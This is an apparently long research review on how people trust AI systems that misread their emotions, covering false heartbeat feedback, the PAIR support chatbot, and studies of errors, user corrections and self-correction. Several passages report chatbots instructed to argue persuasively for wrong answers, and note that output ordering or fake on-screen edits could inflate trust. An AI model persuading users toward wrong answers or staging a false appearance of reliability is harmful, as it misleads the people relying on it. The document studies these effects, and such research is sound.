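Psychologists had been giving people false information about their bodies for decades before wearables arrived. In 1966 Stuart Valins showed men photographs of semi-nude women while playing sounds that the men took to be their own heartbeats. The men preferred the photographs during which their heartbeat had seemed to change. Other men, who heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats, had no such preference. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972), which reports a replication and two further experiments, describes Valins as claiming that believing one's heartbeat has changed is enough to affect behaviour, whether or not it has.

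Later experiments have found related effects. In *Power Modulates Over-Reliance on False Cardiac Arousal When Judging Target Attractiveness*, women looked at photographs of male models while listening to a false heart rate. The false signal affected ratings more in the high-power group than in the low-power or control group, so people who defer to a machine don't necessarily feel powerless. In *The influence of false interoceptive feedback on emotional state*, 60 young adults stood at the edge of a raised surface. Those who received false feedback of a fast heart rate felt more fearful and less stable than those who received slow feedback or none, although their behaviour didn't differ significantly.

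People rarely seem to suspect that feedback about their bodies is false. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, a brain-imaging study, none of the 12 participants said afterwards that the cover story about their heartbeat had made them suspicious.

The false feedback in these studies mostly made people feel more aroused or afraid, but several researchers have tried to use it to calm people down. In EmotionCheck (2016), Costa and colleagues gave people a slow, heartbeat-like vibration on the wrist during a stressful task. *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result as a drop in reported anxiety, but it also describes a study in which neither a slow vibration nor a slow sound changed anxiety ratings.

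Fast heartbeats may have more consistent effects than slow ones. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta and colleagues found that 34 people rated electric shocks as more painful after hearing a falsely fast heartbeat than after hearing an accurate one, while a falsely slow heartbeat made no clear difference. But the effect of speed may also depend on volume. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people who were afraid of heights heard a heartbeat as they walked towards the edge of a roof 20 metres up. Neither speed nor volume had much effect alone, but people were more anxious when the heartbeat was slow and loud, or fast and soft, than when it was fast and loud, or slow and soft.

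These experiments are less relevant to misread emotions than they first appear, because a rhythm on the skin can affect people who don't regard it as a reading of themselves. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017) told people who were about to give a speech that a wristband was measuring their blood pressure. People whose wristband pulsed slowly reported less anxiety than those whose wristband stayed still, and their skin conductance rose less. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, which had only eight participants, a vibration at 120 beats per minute increased anxiety and raised heart rate from about 77 to 84 beats per minute. The body may simply respond to the beat. The best evidence that people respond to the *meaning* of a signal comes from Valins's comparison group and the skin-conductance labels, where the signal stayed the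 same and only the explanation changed.

### Feeling understood by PAIR

Unlike a gauge or a wristband, a conversation gives people the experience of being listened to. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed data on how that experience relates to accuracy. PAIR is a support chatbot with a voice and an animated avatar. It uses a large language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to work out how an event might have produced a feeling and then choose a way to help. Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33 used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions, most of them shorter than three minutes.

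In each session, a participant described an event and rated their feelings from 1 to 9 on valence, arousal and *dominance*, which is how much in control a person feels. The system estimated these ratings from the description. The chatbot then talked with the participant for about ten turns, asking questions, acknowledging the feeling and suggesting something to do. Afterward, the participant rated their feelings again, and the system made new estimates from the whole transcript. Participants also rated how well the chatbot had understood them, from 1 to 7.

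The table gives the average size of the errors, in points on the 9-point scale, and the correlation between estimates and self-reports.

| Scale | Error before conversation | Correlation before | Error after conversation | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Dominance | 1.30 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Arousal | 1.65 | 0.24 | 1.96 | 0.18 |

The valence estimates were fairly good. The same language model without PAIR's reasoning steps had an average error of 1.33, and a method that used only a list of words with known emotional ratings had an error of 1.68. The arousal estimates were poor. When Quan and colleagues reduced them to "low" or "high", the estimates matched the self-reports 62% of the time, against 55% expected by chance. About a fifth of the descriptions were spoken, but the system first converted them to text, which discarded the tone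 of voice.

Talking to participants didn't improve the arousal estimates. On average, self-reported arousal rose by 0.3 points over a session, while Quan and colleagues' figures imply that the system's estimates fell by about 0.6. The system rated people as calmer after its guidance when they were slightly more activated.

Participants nevertheless felt well understood, giving an average rating of 5.45 out of 7. Their ratings showed little correlation with the numerical errors. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation was −0.17 to 0.15 for valence and −0.08 to 0.13 for arousal, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely. The ratings also varied little (standard deviation 0.81), which would make any relationship harder to detect.

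Interviews help explain what the ratings measured. Fourteen participants valued the clarifying and follow-up questions, and one felt well understood after "going back and forth three, four times". Such a feeling may be accurate. A chatbot can correctly identify why an argument with a sister upset someone and still misjudge how agitated that person is. It can also estimate arousal fairly accurately but ask questions that miss the issue, a problem one participant complained about.

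The study separates feeling understood from being read accurately, but it doesn't show people accepting an error displayed to them, because participants never saw the numerical estimates. Some did notice errors in what the chatbot said. Eight described mismatches in intensity, including one who said the chatbot treated her emotions as "way too extreme" and softened her wording in response. That may have produced better replies, but she was then correcting for the chatbot in advance, and the misreadings that would have revealed the problem became less frequent.

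### Why PAIR's correction figures don't show an effect of correcting

PAIR asked participants for a correction whenever they rated its understanding at 4 or below. Valence fell by an average of 0.273 points in sessions with a correction and rose by 0.559 in the others. The difference was statistically significant among the 12 participants who had both kinds of session. If both figures are averages over sessions, the overall average rise of 0.525 implies that about 45 of the 1,093 sessions included a correction.

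These sessions don't show that correcting a chatbot makes people feel worse. Low understanding ratings triggered the corrections, so the sessions had already gone badly by the participants' own account. Feeling worse after a conversation may also lead someone to rate the chatbot's understanding lower. Some corrections concerned the context, the chatbot's memory or the kind of support it offered rather than an emotion, and one participant described correcting "the wrong suggestion".

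Across all sessions, people who felt better understood tended to have larger improvements in valence, but the correlation was only 0.13. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. People often feel better some minutes after a low point anyway, and one participant said that just writing a problem down made it feel smaller.

### Two weeks of use

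Participants' average rating of PAIR's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The valence errors didn't reliably decline over the same period, and neither perceived understanding nor warmth showed a reliable trend. Participants kept using the chatbot about as often but wrote less. Their descriptions of events got about 3.4% shorter each day, which would make them roughly a third shorter by the end of the two weeks.

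Quan and colleagues found more than one reason for the shorter messages. Some participants had learned how few words the chatbot needed, while one shared less because its advice had become repetitive. Another couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. Participants did feel that it was learning about them, rating this 5.37 out of 7. It had a memory of earlier sessions, but recalling someone's job and friends can make a chatbot seem more perceptive without making its estimates of their feelings more accurate.

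Six participants said that the chatbot incorporated their corrections, but nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they eventually stopped making them. The design may explain part of this, because PAIR's memory held at most 150 words and kept only the two most recent corrections. The system also updated the memory only after the evening session, so a correction made in the morning could be missing from a conversation that afternoon.

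These trends come from 19 young people, most of them very familiar with AI. The researchers paid them up to $80 each, and five others withdrew. How participants behaved during two weeks of scheduled check-ins may not predict how people behave when they aren't paid to continue.

### From gauges to fluent chatbots

The evidence that people accept displayed errors comes mainly from gauges, sensors and sounds. A chatbot is easier to contradict, because the user can deny a definite claim like "You sound angry" in the next message, whereas the E-meter offered no way to reply. But chatbots can also be vague. "That sounds like a lot to deal with" fits anger, exhaustion and grief about equally well, so a user who reads their own feeling into it will see no error. A chatbot can also use the user's own words to support a wrong reading, which gives someone inclined to agree more reason to do so than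 a moving needle does.

People may credit a chatbot with hidden access to their feelings, as they might a sensor, even though they know exactly what they typed. The E-meter participants knew what they had typed, and three of them still thought it might have seen through their writing. Fourteen of PAIR's 19 users described occasions when it had inferred feelings or their causes even though they had used no emotion words. One valued its ability to identify the cause of an emotion she couldn't name. PAIR may well have been right, but someone who can't name a feeling has little to check the answer against.

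The heartbeat findings are the least transferable to text chatbots, which don't present users with a heartbeat. They are more relevant to assistants that combine conversation with smartwatch data, like the experimental one from the University of Ottawa. Such an assistant could tell users that they are stressed and cite their heart rate as proof, combining a sensor's authority with a chatbot's fluency.

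A direct test would record people's feelings first, have a chatbot name the right emotion to some and a wrong one to others, and count how many objected. PAIR didn't do this. The closest recent experiment on displayed errors is *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), which asked 29 people to accept or correct a model's scores for how engaged the person in an image looked. In one condition, the researchers secretly replaced each score with 100 minus its value, so that 90% engaged became 10%. Participants mostly corrected these scores, though some found the work frustrating.

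That detection rate is much higher than the E-meter results would suggest, but the conditions made errors easier to detect. Many of the errors were huge, participants could compare each score with a face, and they knew their job was to check. When Subramanya and colleagues left the scores unaltered but told participants that the model had a poor record, people made more and larger corrections than without the warning. How the system was described affected how closely people checked it, much as calling the E-meter intelligent had encouraged people to make excuses for it. Someone telling a chatbot about a bad day has usually had no such warning and isn't trying to check its answers.

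## What happens to trust when users notice a misreading and correct it

If a program calls someone's account of a funeral cheerful, the error is too large for the user to explain away by looking back over the week. The user will probably think less of the program and may also tell it that it was wrong. Noticing an error and correcting it can each affect trust, but researchers have studied them with different kinds of programs. The evidence on noticing includes work on a program that rated people's moods, while the evidence on correcting comes mostly from programs that found faces in photographs or sorted textbook passages.

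### A mood gauge that worked

The earlier E-meter gave random readings, but Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built one that responded to what people wrote. They trained its model on 6,249 short entries in which 164 people had described daily experiences and rated their own mood. The model used the 600 words that best predicted those ratings, each with a positive or negative weight, and the gauge moved as the user typed.

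The model explained a quarter of the variation in mood on entries the researchers held back from training. Its average error was 0.95 points on a scale from −3 to 3, or about 16 points on the gauge's 100-point scale. The 16-point figure is a projection from those earlier entries, because the researchers didn't measure the error for the people who later used the gauge.

Twelve students first tried the E-meter while thinking aloud, and 41 people recruited online then used it on their own. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. In the online study, 23 people saw only the gauge. The other 18 also saw words highlighted in green if the model associated them with good moods and in orange or red if it associated them with bad ones.

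Afterwards, users rated how positive or negative their writing was on a scale from 1 to 7, and used the same scale to say how they thought the E-meter had rated it. *Expectation violation* is the gap between the two ratings. If someone considers their story "strongly negative" (1) and thinks the E-meter rated it "slightly negative" (3), their expectation violation is 2.

Among people who saw only the gauge, the correlation between expectation violation and perceived accuracy was −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. People noticed when the gauge's reading differed from their own view, and they rated it as less accurate. But the correlation probably overstates how closely they were judging the gauge, because asking how far a reading was from someone's own view is nearly the same as asking how accurate it was. They also rated their writing after seeing the gauge, so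 anyone whose view had shifted towards the reading would have reported a smaller gap.

The median user rated the working gauge "accurate", or 6 out of 7, just one step above the median for the random one.

### Why seeing the workings helped some users and hurt others

Among the 18 people who saw the highlighted words, the correlation was only −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. In Springer and Whittaker's regression, when the gauge matched a user's own rating exactly, the predicted accuracy rating was about 7 out of 7 without highlighting and between 5 and 6 with it. As the gap between the gauge and the user's rating grew, predicted accuracy ratings fell steeply without highlighting and slowly with it. Two rows of the published table appear to be swapped, but either way the predictions for the two groups are equal at a gap of about one and a half points. At larger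 gaps, people who saw the highlighting were predicted to give the gauge higher accuracy ratings than people who didn't.

One of the students shows why seeing how the system worked helped after a large error. With only the gauge, this student called the system inaccurate and had no idea how it worked. The highlighting then explained the wrong reading by showing that the system had counted "my best friend" as positive in a story about the friend's arrest. Other users without highlighting guessed that the gauge was measuring their typing speed, and one of the students suspected that its movements were fake.

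Users who already agreed with the gauge didn't need its rating explained, so the highlighting mainly showed them mistakes they would otherwise have missed. One noticed that the model had treated "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter report on the same 41 people, quotes another user: "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The model had learned from 164 diarists what "family" meant to most of them, so it misread the word for someone with an unhappy family.

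The workings may have reduced trust in the second group, but some of that trust was undeserved. Everyone used the same model, which ignored negation and personal history. A user who rated it 7 out of 7 after one good match was overestimating it, and one who dismissed it after a single bad match may have been underestimating it. Ratings that depend less on one lucky or unlucky reading are probably better calibrated. However, the size of the difference is very uncertain because the groups had only 18 and 23 people.

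A chatbot can also point to a user's words, for example by saying that "sick of this" sounded angry. But its explanation may not describe how it reached that reading, whereas the E-meter's highlighting showed nearly the whole calculation.

The E-meter users could notice errors but not report them. They could change a reading only by changing the text, and 17 of the 41 said they had altered their writing to influence the gauge. This made no clear difference to how accurate they thought the gauge was.

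### Late mistakes and frequent mistakes

The E-meter users judged a single piece of writing, but people who use a chatbot every evening see a series of readings. Studies of other kinds of error suggest how repeated readings might affect them.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe, and came first, last or at a random point.

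Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last. It was 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. The classifier was right 13 times out of 14 in both cases, so overall accuracy does not explain the difference. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

The individual comparisons were statistically significant only in the military role, where a severe final mistake lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake. Among the moderators, the difference was 0.55 points and could have been due to chance. Each combination of conditions had only about 23 people, so the study can't show that late mistakes are harmless when less is at stake.

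Trust could recover after an early mistake. One moderator who saw a mistake at the start went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" as correct answers followed. Similarly, a chatbot that misreads someone in its first reply can do better in the rest of the conversation, while a misreading in its last reply becomes the user's final impression. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging outputs so that the last one is correct.

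Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance through bids rather than asking about trust. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Under the bidding rules, it made sense for people to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

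Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and $0.25 when it had failed on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to do more damage because they are more surprising. Such failures did lower participants' stated expectations of AI slightly more, but this barely showed in their bids.

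The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. If people took that record at face value, a chance to win $0.50 was worth $0.45 after one failure in ten and $0.25 after five. They had reason to bid less, since they had to write the instructions themselves and might have done it badly. But if that doubt lowered every bid by the same proportion, the average of $0.27 after one failure should have dropped to $0.15 after five, and it dropped only to $0.21. In Lee and See's terms, resolution was poor. Ten examples are a small sample, though, so some reluctance to draw conclusions from them was reasonable.

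### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In both of those studies, people could see which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they can't. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. The questions were tricky, and people got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, whether it was right or wrong.

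In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer. The 123 participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, the 420 participants had answered the final question correctly with about 95% confidence, and were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The table shows how many people switched, leaving out a version of the third experiment in which the chatbot gave only a one-line hint.

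| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched after four correct answers from the chatbot | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback became much less willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even with feedback, most people who were unsure of their own answer followed a chatbot that had misled them four times in a row.

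Without feedback, participants in the second experiment thought the always-wrong chatbot made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7 for how often it was incorrect), but they followed both equally often. Even people who had seen the correct answers couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. They thought there was about an equal chance that the chatbot was mistaken or that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

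Reliance tended to start high and fall if people saw errors, rather than build up from a low level. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, a newer model, GPT-5, persuaded people in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, while human participants given the same task succeeded in 50%. If users approach emotion inference in the same way, they will trust a chatbot's first readings more than it has earned, and later errors will lower that trust only if users recognise them.

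### How much of the answer the user holds

People can usually judge, at least roughly, whether a chatbot is right to say "you sound angry", whereas they usually can't check its answers about physics. When the feeling is clear, emotion inference is comparable to the experiments that gave feedback, because users know at once when the system has misread them, much as Freel and colleagues' participants could see that an image was harmless. Users should trust the system less after each such error, especially if it is serious or recent.

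Other emotion readings more closely resemble the experiments without feedback. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, the less confident participants were in their own answer, the more easily the chatbot persuaded them. People are often unsure of the arousal and intensity of their own feelings, so errors about these may reduce trust in the system only slightly.

The chatbot also could not change the feedback in the experiments, such as the correct answer to a physics question. But when users check an emotion reading against their own feeling, the reading can influence what they report feeling, as the labels did in the skin-conductance experiment.

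In one respect, though, people should do better with their own emotions than Jones and colleagues' participants did with puzzles, because confidence about being sad is more reliable. The puzzles deliberately included ones that people tend to get wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to being right. Without feedback, 38% to 48% of participants abandoned a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. No one has tested whether a chatbot could persuade people that they were wrong about a strong feeling, but it would be surprising if it persuaded that many.

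### Correcting boxes around faces

To correct an error, the user has to notice it, stop, work out what is wrong and supply something better. There is reason to expect that making corrections raises trust, because earlier research had found that people trust a team leader more if the leader considers their input, and that they are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output.

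*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the opposite. The researchers showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes marking where an AI system had supposedly found human faces. They had placed the boxes by hand and made 18 of the 90 results wrong. All participants judged whether each result was correct, so everyone was looking for errors. Just over half also corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. These participants read that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this believable.

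The people who made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than those who only judged the results. The effects were modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in estimated accuracy. They appeared whether errors became rarer, became more frequent or stayed constant over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise when corrections seemed to work. They suggest that people remember errors better because fixing one takes longer than approving a correct result, though the extra work may also have been annoying.

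Some participants nevertheless gave the system credit for learning. Those who corrected it and then saw fewer errors agreed more strongly that it was using their input correctly than those who saw a constant error rate. The researchers had fixed the order of errors in advance, and the system used none of the participants' input. People can evidently credit their corrections for an improvement they didn't cause, but this doesn't make up for the trust they lose by correcting.

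Unlike the others, the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two factors. In the first of its three experiments, 107 participants did the same face-detection task, with accuracy held constant at 80%. Some fixed errors and others only judged results, and within each group some believed that the system was learning and others didn't.

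Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect. People who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. Differences in trust and estimated accuracy weren't statistically significant, though the difference in estimated accuracy came very close. According to the paper's abstract, correcting lowered both trust and estimated accuracy. That is true of the 2020 experiment, but the tests in the newer one don't establish this.

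The two results support each other less than they seem to, because the effects appeared in different measures. In 2020, correcting the system affected trust and estimated accuracy but not how much people thought the system had changed. In 2026, it affected only the last of these. The 2026 experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. A small negative effect that shows up in different measures would explain the results, but chance could also have contributed. All groups in the 2026 experiment thought accuracy had declined between the first and last rounds, although it hadn't changed.

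### A text classifier that seemed to improve

The second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, replaced the photographs with short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A program classified each passage by subject and listed the five words that had contributed most to the classification. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages. One group reviewed the results and gave no feedback. A second group corrected the program's classifications and rated how relevant the five words were. A third group also replaced words on the list with better ones.

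In both experiments, correcting the program's errors made no significant difference to people's trust in it or their estimates of its accuracy. Those estimates rose between the first and last rounds in all three groups, while the actual accuracy stayed at 80%.

This illusion of improvement didn't depend on giving feedback. People in the first group thought the program improved, even though they had read that their responses would go to researchers for quality control and nobody had told them the program would change. A user might therefore come to believe that a system is getting better without ever correcting it.

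The order of the passages can't fully explain the illusion either. Everyone in the second experiment saw the passages in the same order, so the later ones might have made the program look better. The third experiment varied the order, and the illusion persisted but was weaker. Its participants were computer science students instead of online workers, which may also have affected the result.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the program's reasoning. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so a participant could decide that an odd choice made sense, whereas a box around a dog's face is wrong however long one looks at it. On this view, correcting an objective error draws attention to a failure, while adjusting a subjective judgement feels more like teaching the program to match the user's thinking.

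The experiments don't establish that subjectivity was responsible. The text program explained its decisions and the face detector didn't, and that alone might have made the text program seem more reasonable. The text task was also only partly subjective, because every passage came from one book or the other.

The task was also topic classification, which didn't involve anyone's feelings. A correction to an emotion reading could resemble either task. "I'm not angry" points out a plain error, and the user is the person best placed to know. Deciding whether "worn out" or "low" fits better is more like choosing which words best explain a passage. If the findings carry over, plain corrections should lower trust a little, while more open-ended ones could leave it unchanged as users get used to how the system describes them. The corrected sessions with the support chatbot PAIR can't test this, because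 low ratings triggered the corrections.

### Misunderstandings in conversation

Boxes and word lists leave out much of what makes a misreading unpleasant. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a large technology company to use a chatbot over about four weeks whenever they wanted help with anything from a writing task to a distressing personal situation. After each conversation, participants rated every reply for empathy, from "very poor" to "very good". They also rated seven separate aspects, including whether the chatbot had understood their feelings and whether it had understood their point of view. The study collected 695 conversations between 109 people and models that are now several generations old.

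Participants who received even one poor reply rated the whole conversation as substantially less empathetic and reported being less engaged. This is consistent with the idea that people remember errors more than successes. But participants rated the individual replies after the conversation had ended, so those who were already disappointed may have judged each reply more harshly. They could also have rated a reply as poor because the system gave unwanted advice or didn't account for something they had said earlier, even if it had identified their feeling correctly.

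The participants particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their point of view and suited their circumstances. Their comments showed that they often expected things of the chatbot that they had never stated. For example, a person who asks for help with a difficult email may want reassurance first and feel misunderstood if the chatbot provides only a draft.

Such disappointments are hard to detect from a transcript. Suh and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to estimate how empathetic users had found the chatbot in 672 of the conversations. It chose the right level on a five-level scale 49% of the time. A better model might be more accurate, but a transcript doesn't include expectations that users kept to themselves.

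### Why some users don't correct the system

In the face and textbook experiments, participants had no choice about making corrections. Outside the laboratory, most people can leave an error uncorrected, and the evidence on why they do so is indirect. One reason is that correcting may not work, as several of PAIR's users found. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people became more frustrated with a system that seemed not to use their feedback than with one that never requested any.

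Effort probably matters too. Honeycutt and colleagues review other research in which controls that demanded more thought made people less inclined to use them. Rewording a message, like the E-meter users who changed their text to move the gauge and the PAIR user who softened her wording, can be easier than arguing about the last reply. Some misreadings also don't matter to the task. A user who wants to decline an invitation politely can use the draft and ignore the misplaced sympathy above it.

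Others don't correct the system because they defer to it, like the people who hesitated to change their KnowMe personality profiles. They may trust the system more than they should, while users who have given up may hardly trust it at all. Neither group leaves a correction on record, so a company that counted corrections to estimate how often its chatbot misread people would miss the errors in both cases.

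In Suh and colleagues' study, 151 people submitted at least one conversation, but only 109 completed the study. Many of the other 42 were probably busy. The ratings exclude any who stopped because the chatbot kept misunderstanding them, so the results describe people who were willing to continue.

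## What happens to trust when the system corrects itself

A system can correct its misreading of a user's emotion even if the user doesn't point it out. No experiment appears to have directly tested how this affects trust by showing people a wrong reading of their own emotion and then having the system correct itself. The closest experiments used chatbots that corrected a false health claim or a misspelt word, an image classifier that announced an upgrade, and robots that apologised for interrupting people.

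### A chatbot that was wrong about spinach

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 native English speakers to talk for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew asked about their day and their favourite dish, and said it liked Italian food. When the conversation turned to health, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim. After more small talk, they learned that it was wrong.

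A third of them learned this from Drew, a third from a web page, and a third from a second chatbot introduced as an expert, "Dr. Kerry". The table gives the average ratings of Drew and the average fall in belief, both on 7-point scales.

| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
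| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

Participants rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both measures when Drew made the correction, and both differences were statistically significant. Belief in the false claim fell by similar amounts in all three groups, although a study of this size could have missed a difference of half a point.

The sample was also smaller than it appears. The degrees of freedom in the main tests, which depend on the number of people included, imply that Sen and Lee analysed about 102 participants. Their correlations are consistent with groups of 33, 33 and 36. Sen and Lee don't explain in the main text what happened to the other 18. If more dissatisfied people dropped out of one group than another, the comparison could be biased.

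Sen and Lee also conclude that a social bond with a chatbot makes a correction more persuasive only if that chatbot makes it. When Drew made the correction, people who reported telling Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. However, the Drew group had only 33 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. Sen and Lee report that four ratings of Drew together explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change in this group. That figure is probably far too high, because the accompanying statistics are consistent with a regression without a constant term, which counts the average change as variation explained.

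### Did self-correction leave Drew undamaged?

According to Sen and Lee, self-correction was the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. The experiment can't establish this, because participants rated Drew only once, at the end, and there was no group in which Drew made no mistake. If an error-free Drew would have scored 6 for trustworthiness, self-correction lowered trust by about 0.4 points and outside correction lowered it by about 1.2. But the data also fit an error-free score of 5.2, in which case self-correction raised trust. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some people in the self-correction group didn't fully regain their trust.

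Harm from the outside correction may explain part of the gap. People who met Dr. Kerry rated the expert higher than Drew, and the contrast may have made Drew look worse. One of them decided Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie.

The self-correcting Drew also had an advantage unrelated to admitting a mistake. The correction was a short discussion in which the chatbot asked participants for their reasoning, presented evidence against the claim and invited them to reflect. In one group Drew led this discussion just before the ratings, while the other groups got the evidence from another source. Participants may have rated the self-correcting Drew as more expert partly because they had just heard it argue well. A group in which Drew corrected somebody else's false claim would have separated the two explanations.

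The result may transfer only to some misread emotions. Most people can't tell from their own experience how much iron spinach contains, so Drew volunteered a mistake that many would never have discovered. Admitting an error the user has already noticed, such as calling a tired person angry, is less impressive than admitting a misjudged level of arousal, which the user might not have noticed.

### Corrected typing errors

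Typing errors are much less serious than false health claims, but research on them includes the error-free comparison that Sen and Lee lacked. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of studies with 3,399 people in total, including one in which 385 people had a live chat with "Angela", a pre-programmed chatbot that asked them personal questions. For about half of them, Angela typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", and corrected each error in a follow-up message. These people rated Angela's humanness at 3.99 out of 7, compared with 3.27 among those who saw no errors.

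The paper's abstract also says that agents who corrected a typing error seemed more helpful. This was true when people saw only an agent's greeting. When they saw a screenshot of it, helpfulness averaged 5.12 with a corrected error and 4.02 without one. When they watched it appear line by line, the averages were 4.59 and 4.10. But in the live chat with Angela, which is closer to a conversation about feelings, the averages were 4.91 and 4.70, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that this was because Angela only asked questions and had no problem to solve. A small cue may also matter more when people see only a greeting.

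Another live-chat experiment, with 518 people, tested whether the error or the correction made the difference. Average humanness was 4.07 when the chatbot corrected its typing errors, 3.50 when it left them uncorrected and 3.45 when it made none. Many people in the uncorrected group couldn't identify the errors afterwards, but excluding these people didn't change the result.

Corrected errors had a smaller effect on people who knew they were watching a chatbot. In the experiment with the line-by-line greeting, a corrected error raised humanness from 3.14 to 4.97 when the researchers hadn't said what the agent was, but only from 2.53 to 3.25 when they had called it a chatbot. Most people who confide in a chatbot know what it is, so the smaller increase is more relevant to them.

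People don't seem to expect this. In a pilot study, 403 people predicted how interested customers would be in dealing with different agents. Their predictions averaged 3.80 for an agent that made and corrected typing errors and 5.76 for one that made none.

Typing errors are a poor proxy for misread emotions. Bluvstein and colleagues found that people didn't treat a typo as evidence about an agent's general competence. A chatbot that tells a tired person "you sound angry" has failed at the task itself, so the user has more reason to judge it less competent.

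### Simulated second thoughts

Designers can also make a chatbot appear to revise its words when it has no mistake to fix. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) compared three versions of a chatbot that discussed hobbies. One replied quickly, one typed with pauses, and one paused and also edited its text on screen. The software chose at random what to delete, insert or replace, sometimes swapping a word for a synonym, so the edits were not based on any reassessment of the answer.

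The analysis includes only 11 of the 20 people recruited. Six preferred the self-editing version, three the fast one and two the one that only paused. The self-editing version scored 2.91 out of 5 for human likeness, the fast one 2.45 and the pausing one 1.73. It also scored slightly higher than the fast version for competence and friendliness, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

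Zhou and Hu suggest that self-editing improved perceived trustworthiness, but the ratings they list don't include trust. Some participants found the self-editing version more "genuine". Another found its attempt to imitate human behaviour "creepy", and one thought the visible edits were unfinished output that the program should have hidden. At most, this pilot study gives a reason to run a larger one.

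### An upgrade that never happened

The experiment in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) found something different from what Sen and Lee report when they cite it. They say that showing that a system had actually improved raised trust above its starting level.

Pareek and colleagues asked 300 people to judge an AI system's labels for pictures of either shapes or animals. Half of the pictures were familiar, such as rectangles or cats, so mistakes were obvious. The other half were obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented, so participants had to decide whether to believe the system. The system was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. When accuracy dropped, average trust on a 1-to-7 scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from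 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

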